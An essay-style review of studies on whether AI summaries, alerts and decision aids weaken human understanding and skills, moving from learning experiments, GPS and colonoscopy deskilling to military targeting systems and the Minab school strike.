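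So sketchers typically missed a fact that the computer used, while pilots given a suggestion tended to overlook an uncertainty it didn't account for. Sketching didn't guarantee a safe choice either. The one sketcher who flew between the storms on the third flight had chosen each leg separately, without comparing whole routes. Another went all the way round the weather to the east and used 24% more fuel than necessary.

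The sketchers' routes on the third flight also varied much more than the other pilots' routes. If the sketchers had compared notes, some might have noticed what others had missed. People who all rely on one briefing are much less likely to catch each other's oversights this way.

In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Students with the aid got about six fewer right on the 12 events where it gave no advice or wrong advice, and about 11 more right on the other 88. If those rates had held, the aid would have stopped improving the total once it failed on roughly 20% of events. But this calculation counts every event equally, and for a flood officer, missing one flooding height might matter more than getting a dozen gauge readings right.

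The officer also selects information differently from a system that writes summaries. When she rings the patrol at the weakest stretch of the embankment, she chooses her question before she knows the answer, and she will hear the answer even if it is reassuring. The system has all the answers before it chooses among them, so it can select them by what they contain. If the officer asks too few questions, she will be poorly informed, but the answers won't push her towards one conclusion as long as she takes account of where she asked and weighs each answer fairly.

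People often fail to do that. When someone explains away a report because it doesn't fit her explanation, which Sieck and colleagues call preserving a frame, the result is the same as if a summary had left the report out. The officer who makes her own calls at least knows whom she called and whom she didn't, which is most of what she needs to correct for her own selection. She should probably write down whom she called, since the pilots confidently remembered indicators that had never appeared.

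## Do people understand less when they are given AI summaries and alerts?

An officer can understand less from a complete, accurate and balanced briefing than from the reports themselves. This follows from the arguments for building context personally, because the system has made the connections for her. Researchers have recently begun to test this prediction with language models, the kind of program that would write her briefing. In most of these experiments, people studied material at their own pace and had no decision to make. One experiment put people under severe time pressure, but it used spoken alerts only a few words long.

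### Learning from links or from a summary

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 participants in all. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject with either Google search or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice.

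Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports that across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries rather than web search spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into the advice they gave, and felt less strongly that it was their own. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person.

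In the first experiment, ChatGPT may simply have given people different facts from the ones they would have found on websites. To address this, Melumad and Yun ran a second experiment in which 1,979 people typed a single query and all received the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, on how to lead a healthier life, both groups used Google, but one saw ordinary search results and the other saw AI Overview, Google's generated summary. In another version, the summary came with live web links. People still reported shallower knowledge from the summaries.

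The second experiment is the most useful for the flood officer because it separates searching from connecting. Yun, in a statement from his university, NMSU, credits traditional search with making people pose queries, compare sources and combine them. In this experiment everybody posed one query and nobody could refine it, so any benefit of having links must have come mostly from choosing which pages to read and combining what was in them. An officer with forty reports on paper is in much the same position. The result therefore supports having her do some of the connecting, but it provides little evidence about whether she should collect the reports.

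The version with live links is also relevant because AI briefing systems often cite their sources so that users can check them. Someone who already has an answer has less reason to open the source, and providing links evidently did not eliminate the difference.

None of this shows how much people understood. Participants rated the depth of their own knowledge, which people often misjudge. The advice they wrote is better evidence, but they received the same pay however good it was, so a person could understand gardening quite well and still write only three lines about it. Those who had just read a tidy summary may also have felt they had little to add.

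infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes how 1,501 evaluators rated advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found advice written after reading AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it. The gap therefore wasn't only in the writers' opinion of themselves. The ratings don't show that the shorter advice was wrong, though, since readers may prefer more detail.

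The abstract and Hedrih's account give the direction of these differences but not their size. The size matters because small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. If 1,979 people are divided evenly into two groups, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough, and few agencies would redesign a briefing system for a difference that small.

Gardening and healthy living are everyday subjects that most people already know something about. Hedrih notes that the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered more to the participants, but none of the participants had to act on what they had learned while the situation changed.

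### A chatbot or a notepad

In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) tested pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England. They recruited 405 pupils and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two passages of about 385 words for 10 to 15 minutes each, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban missile crisis.

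For one passage, every pupil had a GPT-3.5 chatbot that would answer up to 20 questions. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, and 160 took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, they all took a test they hadn't been told about. Some questions asked for details stated in the text. The comprehension questions were harder, because pupils had to connect statements from different parts of the passage and infer things it only implied. This is close to what the officer does when she connects the river with the road. The markers didn't know which method a pupil had used. The average scores were as follows.

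| Test (maximum score) | Group 1, chatbot | Group 1, notes | Group 2, chatbot | Group 2, chatbot and notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Details from the text (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils did better with notes than with the chatbot on all three measures. The effect on comprehension was 0.38 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less (0.14), and the improvement was barely statistically significant. Pupils with both notes and the chatbot asked it about six questions on average, compared with nine for pupils with only the chatbot, so each activity may have taken attention from the other.

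The experiment can't show whether the chatbot harmed comprehension, because Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the passage. Note-taking is a well-tested way to learn from a text, and it could have worked better than the chatbot even if the chatbot was better than reading alone. The pupils were also more practised at note-taking. About half often or always took notes when they studied, while only about 15% used a language model that often. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards. A better one would explain the missile crisis more clearly, though it might also leave pupils with less to work out.

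Extra time doesn't seem to explain the result. Pupils spent about a minute longer when they took notes, but time on the task did not predict their scores.

Pupils also misjudged what had helped them. They rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding than note-taking, and 42% preferred it, against 27% who preferred notes. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes were that it did the work for them. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar mismatch in an earlier experiment, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods. If an agency asks its officers whether the new briefings help them understand floods, they could easily say yes even if the briefings don't help.

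### When summaries help

Several experiments have found that AI summaries improve comprehension. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment by Yuan and others in which people learned from a video alone, a video with a generated text summary, or a video with a generated mind map. The summary and the mind map each improved scores on an immediate test. In an experiment by Morita and others, readers of digital stories scored higher when the stories came with AI-generated pictures or summaries, and highest when the summaries were images.

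In both experiments, people received the summary in addition to the original, so they saw the main points twice and could use the summary to see how the parts of the original fit together. An officer would have the same advantages if she read all forty reports as well as the four-line briefing, but she usually gets the briefing because she doesn't have time to read the reports.

*ReLay* (2026) comes closer to her case, since its 50 participants relied on summaries. They read fixed plain-language summaries by human writers, and summaries that a language model produced in conversation with them. They understood more with the interactive summaries, although these were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398. Being able to ask about whatever they hadn't understood may explain the gain, but people who asked more questions, or longer ones, did not gain noticeably more. With only 50 people, the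 study could have missed a modest relationship, and the number of questions doesn't measure their quality. The two kinds of summary also differed in author, length and wording, so the reason for the gain remains unclear. Nobody in this comparison built the context themselves, but it shows that one supplied summary can leave people understanding more than another.

Broader reviews of education are more favourable still. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that all associate language model use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, though it calls the evidence provisional. One reason for caution, which Kreijkes and colleagues draw from another review, is that several experiments let students use the model during the test. Scores then partly measure the model's work. That may be a fair test of how a flood room performs on an ordinary night, but it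 doesn't show what the officer would know if her screens failed.

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports no clear difference in how well students wrote after using a language model. In the experiment, 50 undergraduates wrote essays, some with a model and some without, and two weeks later all of them wrote without one. Those who had used the model scored 6.50 on average and the others 6.23. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.6-point advantage for the model's users to a 1.1-point disadvantage, so the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. It also measured writing quality, which is only loosely related to understanding.

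### Asking questions or looking at a dashboard

An officer might also learn about the flood by asking an AI system questions, one at a time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compares questioning an AI system with using a conventional dashboard of charts and tables. The researchers assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to one or the other and gave each person three tasks, each requiring more pieces of information than the last.

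People who used the chat system reported less mental workload overall and finished the easier tasks sooner. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither system consistently made decisions more accurate. Participants did not prefer to base later decisions on the chat system alone.

Figliè and colleagues measured decisions, time and workload, but did not separately test understanding. Still, the pattern fits the difference between the two formats. A dashboard shows several facts together, whereas a conversation gives them one at a time, so the user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. An officer who asks about the river at 14:00 and the road at 14:10 gets both facts she needs, but does not see them side by side. The tasks also did not change while people worked on them, whereas a flood would.

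### Alerts that leave something out

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) studied people who had seconds to act. Participants monitored four simulated delivery drones on a grid of 24 changing readings, six per drone, including battery level, altitude and wind speed. During each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four readings became critical, and participants had to click on each one. Critical readings didn't flash or change colour, so participants had to notice the value itself or follow a voice assistant's alerts.

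Each of the 114 participants worked with one of two assistants. The ordinary one announced each problem in full and in order, for example "drone 3, battery low", until it had used up its speaking time, and then it only beeped. The other, called the pragmatic planner, kept an estimate of what the listener already knew. If she had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, the planner might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce a problem she didn't expect.

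The planner relies on a model of how listeners interpret incomplete messages. When a listener hears an alert u, the probability she gives to its being about problem p is

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

Here P(p) is how likely she thought the problem was before hearing the alert, and S(u | p) is how likely a speaker would be to use that alert for that problem. Suppose "battery low" could equally well refer to drone 2 or drone 3. If her briefing made trouble with drone 3's battery six times as likely as trouble with drone 2's, she will be about 86% sure that the alert means drone 3. Without the briefing she would be 50% sure, and naming the drone would be useful, because the planner weighs the listener's likely certainty against the time each alert takes to say.

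Each participant completed 20 scenes, each preceded by a briefing. The briefings covered about 75% of the coming problems in half the scenes and about 30% in the other half. Participants with the planner caught 85.8% of all problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the ordinary assistant. Most of this advantage came after the less complete briefings, when participants with the planner caught 86.0% and those with the ordinary assistant caught 74.5%. After the fuller briefings, they caught 85.7% and 82.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

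The two assistants had similar amounts of speaking time, but the ordinary one used much of it on problems that people already expected. It had no time left by the end of a scene, so it announced none of the 332 latest problems, and people caught 47.3% of them. With the planner, which announced 83.2% of the late problems, people caught 89.5% of them.

Both groups had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether either way of alerting people is better than no help. The 47.3% can't be used as a result for an unaided group, because those participants had still received a briefing, heard the beeps, and listened to alerts earlier in the scene. The assistants also differed in which problems they announced and when, as well as in how much they said, so the benefit may have little to do with the messages being short.

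Participants' first click was correct after 92.7% of the incomplete alerts, although the words alone would have led to the right reading 29.0% of the time. Part of this success must have come from the screen, since anyone who hears "battery low" can look at four battery levels and see which has dropped. But participants also combined the message with what they already knew. Among the readings an alert might have meant, the odds of a first click were 58% higher for one that the participant had expected to become critical, even after Das and colleagues allowed for the number on display.

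### Acting in time without a better picture afterwards

After each scene, participants marked each of the 24 readings as critical, not critical or "maybe". Das and colleagues expected those with the planner to be more accurate, but that group's average error was only 0.020 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.089 lower to 0.048 higher. So participants with the planner missed about a third fewer problems as they happened, but were not reliably better at identifying afterwards what had gone wrong.

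Das and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have formed a correct belief about each problem, acted on it and then forgotten it. One participant said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Alternatively, the planner may have helped people act in time without helping them form a fuller picture of the scene in the first place.

Suppose a series of alerts prompts the flood officer to turn back buses, close a bridge and move a crew, all at the right time. If the first explanation is right, she understood why each action was needed when she took it, and a written log might be enough for her to reconstruct the evening. If the second is right, she was responding to one prompt after another. Had the alerts stopped halfway through, she might not have known how the closed bridge affected the route she had just given the buses.

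To tell the explanations apart, Das and colleagues suggest asking about a problem right after the click and again at the end of the scene. If people answer well the first time and badly the second, they formed the belief but later lost it or couldn't recall it. If they do no better with the planner than without it even the first time, the alerts probably led them to react correctly but added little to their understanding.

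A more basic limit is that the existing questions test only perception in Endsley's sense, meaning whether participants knew which readings became critical. They don't test whether participants understood what a failing battery and a rising wind together mean for a delivery. A participant could have forgotten half the readings and still have understood how one problem made another worse.

Experience with the planner may also help. People's errors about the scene fell faster over the 20 scenes with the planner than with the ordinary assistant, so a longer session might have produced a difference in the planner's favour. But the experimenters wrote the briefings, so the planner had exact information about what they covered, which a real system would lack. In a flood room, the system would have to estimate what the officer had read and remembered, and if the estimate was wrong, "road closing"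 could send her to the wrong road.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from when researchers tested people. In the video experiment, people took the test straight away, and the summaries helped. In the school experiment, students took it three days later, and those with the chatbot did worse than those with notes. A summary may well help people repeat the main points for an hour, while working through the material helps them remember those points for longer. An officer needs to know the main points at 17:30, and she needs to remember them later when she hands over to the next shift or explains her decisions to an inquiry. However, the video experiment compared summaries with nothing extra and the school experiment compared a chatbot with notes, so we can't attribute the different results to the delay alone.

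Whether and when people have to produce something also seems to matter. Everyone in the gardening experiment had to write advice after reading, yet those who had read summaries wrote less of it, so the writing task evidently didn't make up the difference. The pupils with notepads produced something while they were reading, when they could still go back to the passage and fix what they hadn't understood. In the drone task, people had to supply the missing part of an alert, much as Slamecka and Graf's students completed a word from its first letter. That was enough for them to click correctly, but it didn't give them a more accurate overall picture. An officer who fills in a blank in her briefing may likewise make fewer connections than one who has to write down what the briefing implies for the evacuation.

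The reading experiments are hardest to apply when time is short. Pupils had at least ten minutes for a passage that most of them could read in two or three, and people who learned about gardens from websites spent longer on it than those who used summaries. The officer with 400 reports and an hour doesn't have that extra time. None of these experiments gave one group a summary and another the originals, set both the same short deadline, and compared what they understood. The results on websites and notes are therefore a better guide to how she should prepare when she has time than to what she should read when she doesn't.

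## Does relying on supplied context weaken the ability to build it?

An officer who reads only a summary may understand today's flood poorly but still be able to work out next month's from raw reports, or may understand today's well but lose that ability. Most of the experiments described so far measured how well people handled or understood the case in front of them. To find out whether an ability has weakened, researchers have to follow people for months or years. People who use an aid for that long have usually chosen to, which makes the aid's effect hard to separate from other differences between them and people who don't use it.

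### Losing the practice that hard cases demand

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument, using operators of industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, including the emergencies that the machine can't handle. Emergencies take more skill than ordinary running, but operators would have practised that skill during the ordinary running that the machine now does. So a more reliable machine leaves operators less prepared for its failures.

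Bainbridge thought such an operator would lack two things, the first of which is a picture of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. During that time they made predictions and decisions they would need later, which are more useful than a list of readings. An officer who takes over a flood response at 17:00 lacks this picture, but she can build one in half an hour if she knows how.

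The other kind of knowledge is how the process behaves, which an operator needs to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and Bainbridge held that they acquire this kind only by using it and seeing whether it works, so half an hour of preparation won't restore it. There was already some concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits couldn't be expected to have. A flood agency could have the same problem for years without noticing, because the officers checking the briefings would have learned to work from raw reports.

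The argument applies even if the machine never breaks down. Someone who monitors a plant has to know what it should be doing to notice when it isn't doing it. Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so asking the operator to keep a log won't guarantee that she pays attention.

Bainbridge did not test any of this on operators over time. She cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth, but these studies don't show that years of monitoring make skilled operators lose their skill. The operators she describes had also given up control of the plant, whereas an officer with a briefing still gets practice at making decisions. If Bainbridge is right, we should expect the officer to lose the ability to find and connect the facts, rather than the ability to decide.

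### What people learn when a phone shows the way

Satellite navigation is the closest everyday parallel. It tells people where they are and how to get somewhere, but they still walk or drive themselves. The parallel is imperfect because "turn left" is a recommendation as well as information.

Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) asked 66 people to find their way on foot along six short city routes, each with three turns. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that 22 of them used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. A researcher led the other 21 along each route before they walked it alone. GPS users stopped more often and walked further than map users. After each walk, participants estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) notes that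 GPS users did worse on both tasks than the guided group. That comparison is a little unfair, since the guided group had walked each route twice.

Ishikawa and colleagues suggested that people were unused to the technology, that the small screen could not always show both the walker's position and the destination, and that people looked at the phone instead of the street. Phones have improved since then, and nearly everyone is used to them. But Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues found in *Online mobile map effect* (2021) that people learned a route less well with a smartphone map than with a paper one, so unfamiliarity probably isn't the whole explanation.

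These experiments tested people on a route they had just walked, which is like asking the officer why the riverside road matters after she has read a summary. They can't show whether years of GPS use make people worse at finding their way somewhere new without it. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) say in *How is GPS used?* that little research has examined this.

### Drivers in a maze without GPS

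Dahmani and Bohbot interviewed 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers then explored virtual mazes without any navigation aid.

In one maze, 12 paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw neighbouring paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn where the objects lay relative to the landmarks, or they could learn a rule such as "when I see the pyramids, go left". The experimenters then paired the paths differently, so a path that used to be on the left might now be on the right. People who followed the rule went the wrong way, while those who had learned where the objects were could still choose correctly. The blocked culvert tests the flood officer similarly, because it makes the memorised deadline wrong.

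Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse the first time they faced the new pairs (r = −0.22). In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26) and drew poorer maps of it afterwards (r = −0.22). They took about as many attempts as other drivers to learn either maze.

Correlations of this size account for only 5% to 7% of the differences between people, and they may be due to chance. Dahmani and Bohbot tested only for effects in the direction they predicted. With 50 people, a two-sided test gives p-values of about .12 for a correlation of −0.22 and .07 for −0.26. They also compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 maze scores, and making 33 comparisons raises the odds that some correlations appear by chance.

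About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had got worse at drawing the maze (r = −0.52) and at their second attempt with the new pairs (r = −0.68). These are large correlations, but with so few people the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. Among the 50 drivers, GPS hours were related to the first attempt and hardly at all to the second, whereas among the 13 they were related only to the second. The second attempt partly measures how well people learn from their mistakes, so both results could be right, but they don't support each other much.

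Nobody assigned these drivers to use GPS, so poor navigators may have used it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that drivers who used GPS more did not rate their sense of direction lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to how people did in the mazes. They had no clear relation to any score in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the new pairs. A driver could use GPS because she navigated badly and still think her sense of direction was fine. The follow-up deals with part of the problem by allowing for how well each person did at the start, but it can't rule out that some drivers were already getting worse and used GPS more as a result.

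### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The software doesn't brief the doctor or connect facts, so the evidence applies to the flood officer only indirectly, through the effect the software may have on an experienced doctor's ability to spot polyps unaided.

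*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

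| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas didn't change.

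The last row of the table does not fit well with the idea that doctors had lost a skill, because even with the software on, they found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Perhaps the software made up for only half of what they had lost. But something else may have lowered the rate in all examinations, most obviously the suspension of Poland's national screening programme at the start of 2022. As a result, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

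Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which would help to decide between these explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, regards this as an important gap. She also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after the adjustments, and points out that the paper doesn't make clear how patients entered the later group. The doctors' detection rate was below the American target of 35% to begin with, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher rates. The study included no centres that went without AI over the same months, so the researchers couldn't tell whether rates were falling anyway.

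Even if the software caused the whole decline, the doctors may have kept their ability to recognize adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without them. That seems more likely than a loss of skill within three months, given that the doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Patients would be harmed just as much, but a lapse of attention might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

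Detection with AI was no better than in the earlier months, but a comparison using only the later months would suggest that AI raised it from 22.4% to 25.3%. A flood agency could misjudge its own system in the same way if it compared nights with and without briefings after two winters, because performance on the unaided nights may have got worse. Budzyń and colleagues think such a decline might explain part of the benefit found in randomised trials of the software. Zhou replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors in each trial had already been using AI.

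### Can the aid teach?

By contrast, a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The study covered three years at one centre and more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start improved, even in examinations without AI. Those with lower initial rates neither improved significantly nor got worse.

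The editorial attributes the decline in Poland especially to less experienced endoscopists, but everyone in that study was experienced. The results for strong performers are harder to reconcile, because they improved at Okumura's centre, while the two Polish centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average, which may explain some of the Polish result. Okumura's study also has weaknesses. It covered a single centre, the team included developers of the software, and the doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

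The software could still plausibly teach. A doctor who is already searching the screen learns at once that she has missed something when the software marks it. A flood briefing would give an officer similar feedback only if she had formed her own view of the river before reading it. In 1983, Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from displays that presented information so well that they could take it in without thinking. She called this speculation, and the studies of endoscopists can't settle it, because spotting a polyp requires connecting far fewer facts than working out an evacuation deadline. The earlier experiment in which some undergraduates wrote an essay with a language model can't settle it either, because a single essay is too little use to build or erase a skill.

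### Telling loss from substitution

An officer who stops reading raw reports may have lost the ability to build context from them, or she may just be leaving that job to the system. People who own calculators do little long division, but many still could. Watching the officer work with the system can't show which is true, so she has to be tested without it.

The test should use a flood the officer hasn't seen, ideally on a different river. In her own district, she might get the right deadline just by remembering that the riverside road floods at 4.1 metres. The test should also come some weeks after she last used the system, because the next morning she may still be following the pattern of the last briefing, and what she picked up from it may fade.

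A poor score on such a test could still mean that she is only rusty. Testing her again after a few practice floods would help show whether she is. If she is back to her old standard by the end of an afternoon, the agency needs to schedule refreshers. Otherwise, it may need to train her from the beginning.

Her score also needs a comparison. The cleanest design would randomly assign some officers to two winters of briefings and others to two winters of raw reports, and test both groups unaided before and after. The Montreal drivers navigated new mazes without aid, but they had chosen how much GPS to use. The Polish doctors examined new patients without the software, but there was no comparison group of doctors who had never had it.

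### When a lost skill matters

Someone could accept that the skill fades but argue that the loss doesn't matter. Few people can navigate by the stars, yet ships are safer than they used to be. If the briefing system is always available and always right, an officer who can't read raw reports has lost nothing she needs.

An agency can prepare for an outage by installing a backup or by keeping a few people in practice to call in. A system that is running but wrong is a harder problem, because somebody has to judge its output every night.

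The value of an officer's own judgment depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a practised officer catches 80% of wrong briefings but also overrules 2% of correct ones, while an officer out of practice catches 20% and never overrules a correct one. If 100 of every 1,000 briefings are wrong, the practised officer misses 20 errors and overrules 18 correct briefings, for a total of 38 bad decisions, while her colleague makes 80. If only ten are wrong, the practised officer makes about 22 bad decisions and her colleague makes eight. Practice helps when more than about 3% of briefings are wrong. That threshold would be lower if a missed flood did more harm than a needless correction.

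The reply is right about a sufficiently reliable system, but the agency has to know that its own system is reliable enough. The agency will discover some errors when floods go badly. To find the rest, it needs people who can read the reports and tell that a briefing was wrong, which is the skill it was proposing to give up. Bainbridge adds that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the person who has to approve them has an impossible task. An agency in that position shouldn't count the officer's approval as a safeguard.

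Keeping the skill takes time away from other work. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She wanted the training to cover general strategies, since operators can't rehearse a fault that no one has foreseen. Officers whose system fails every week will get practice from the failures, but she suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest spending on training.

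## What has use in military headquarters and hospitals shown?

Military staffs already use AI systems that do far more than summarise reports, and some hospitals use language models to summarise patients' records. Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, the users are professionals doing their own jobs. But military officials mostly publish figures on speed and volume, and a staff can strike more targets in a day without understanding them any better.

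### What Maven and NGC2 do before a commander decides

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, gathers intelligence for US commanders and helps them choose targets. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike plans. It also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Maven therefore performs a good deal of decision automation as well as information automation, although officers still decide whether to strike.

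Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses of AI in *Stop Saying "AI"*, because each has its own problems. An officer watching drone footage on a Maven map is in a different position from one approving the top entry on a ranked list, even though both use the same software. Wood and colleagues also say that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about public descriptions of Maven.

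A Pentagon official told a conference in September that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands under a 1 October agreement. The Corps had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Depending on how the application works, fewer marines may now have to decide what belongs in a report. Poland had also signed a contract for Maven by the end of November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

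Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the U.S. Army's planned replacement for the separate systems it uses to manage fires, logistics and airspace. It combines their data so that everyone from a soldier to a corps headquarters can run AI applications on it. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to Edwards (2026), in *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort*. In July the Army tested the system for ten days in the California desert with about 10,000 participants. The commander of one test division called it "functional but not optimized", according to Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Equipment overheated at around 43°C, drones lost their links among the hills, and soldiers cooled satellite terminals with wet T-shirts, according to GeekWeek's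 *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, which cites American press reports. A commander who relies on such a network for her picture of the battle needs some way to work without it.

Officials usually describe the benefit as speed. In *Army leaders*, the US Army's statement on the July exercise, the vice chief of staff said it was testing "decision speed at the operational level". The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the September conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day they hit more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. These figures don't show how long anyone spent considering a target, because many people worked at once and staffs may have prepared some targets long before. They also don't show how many the same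 forces would have struck without Maven.

Military Times cites Defense Department data in which Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, but that figure measures the software, not the officers using it. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, credits the Army with collecting feedback from users of NGC2. User feedback can reveal a confusing screen, but it may not reflect how well users understand. The English pupils who rated a chatbot as more helpful than taking notes had understood less with it.

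### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall had separated it from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website.

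An American intelligence analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, says the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official database staffs use to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database and commanders never received the note.

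AI's role in the Minab school strike is harder to determine. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI and had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports Palantir's reply that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials have blamed people for feeding Maven outdated data. The Pentagon has not released the full investigation, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school independently.

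These accounts are compatible. The error in the database was years old, and a staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. If the investigators are right, Maven contributed to the error because people thought it ran a check that it didn't. Skitka's students missed events their aid did not announce, and a staff that expects a warning about old intelligence will likewise assume the intelligence is current when no warning appears. The officials also blamed cuts in staff who worked on protecting civilians and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much each of these factors mattered.

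Looking directly might also have helped at Minab. Recent satellite images showed separate entrances and a playground, so an officer who asked for a fresh look, as Napoleon did with his directed telescope, would have had a good chance of seeing that the site was no longer a naval building. But she would have needed a reason to ask about that one building out of a thousand.

A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools might well catch the next similar error if they have access to the conflicting information. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

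### Will staffs interpret more if they assemble less?

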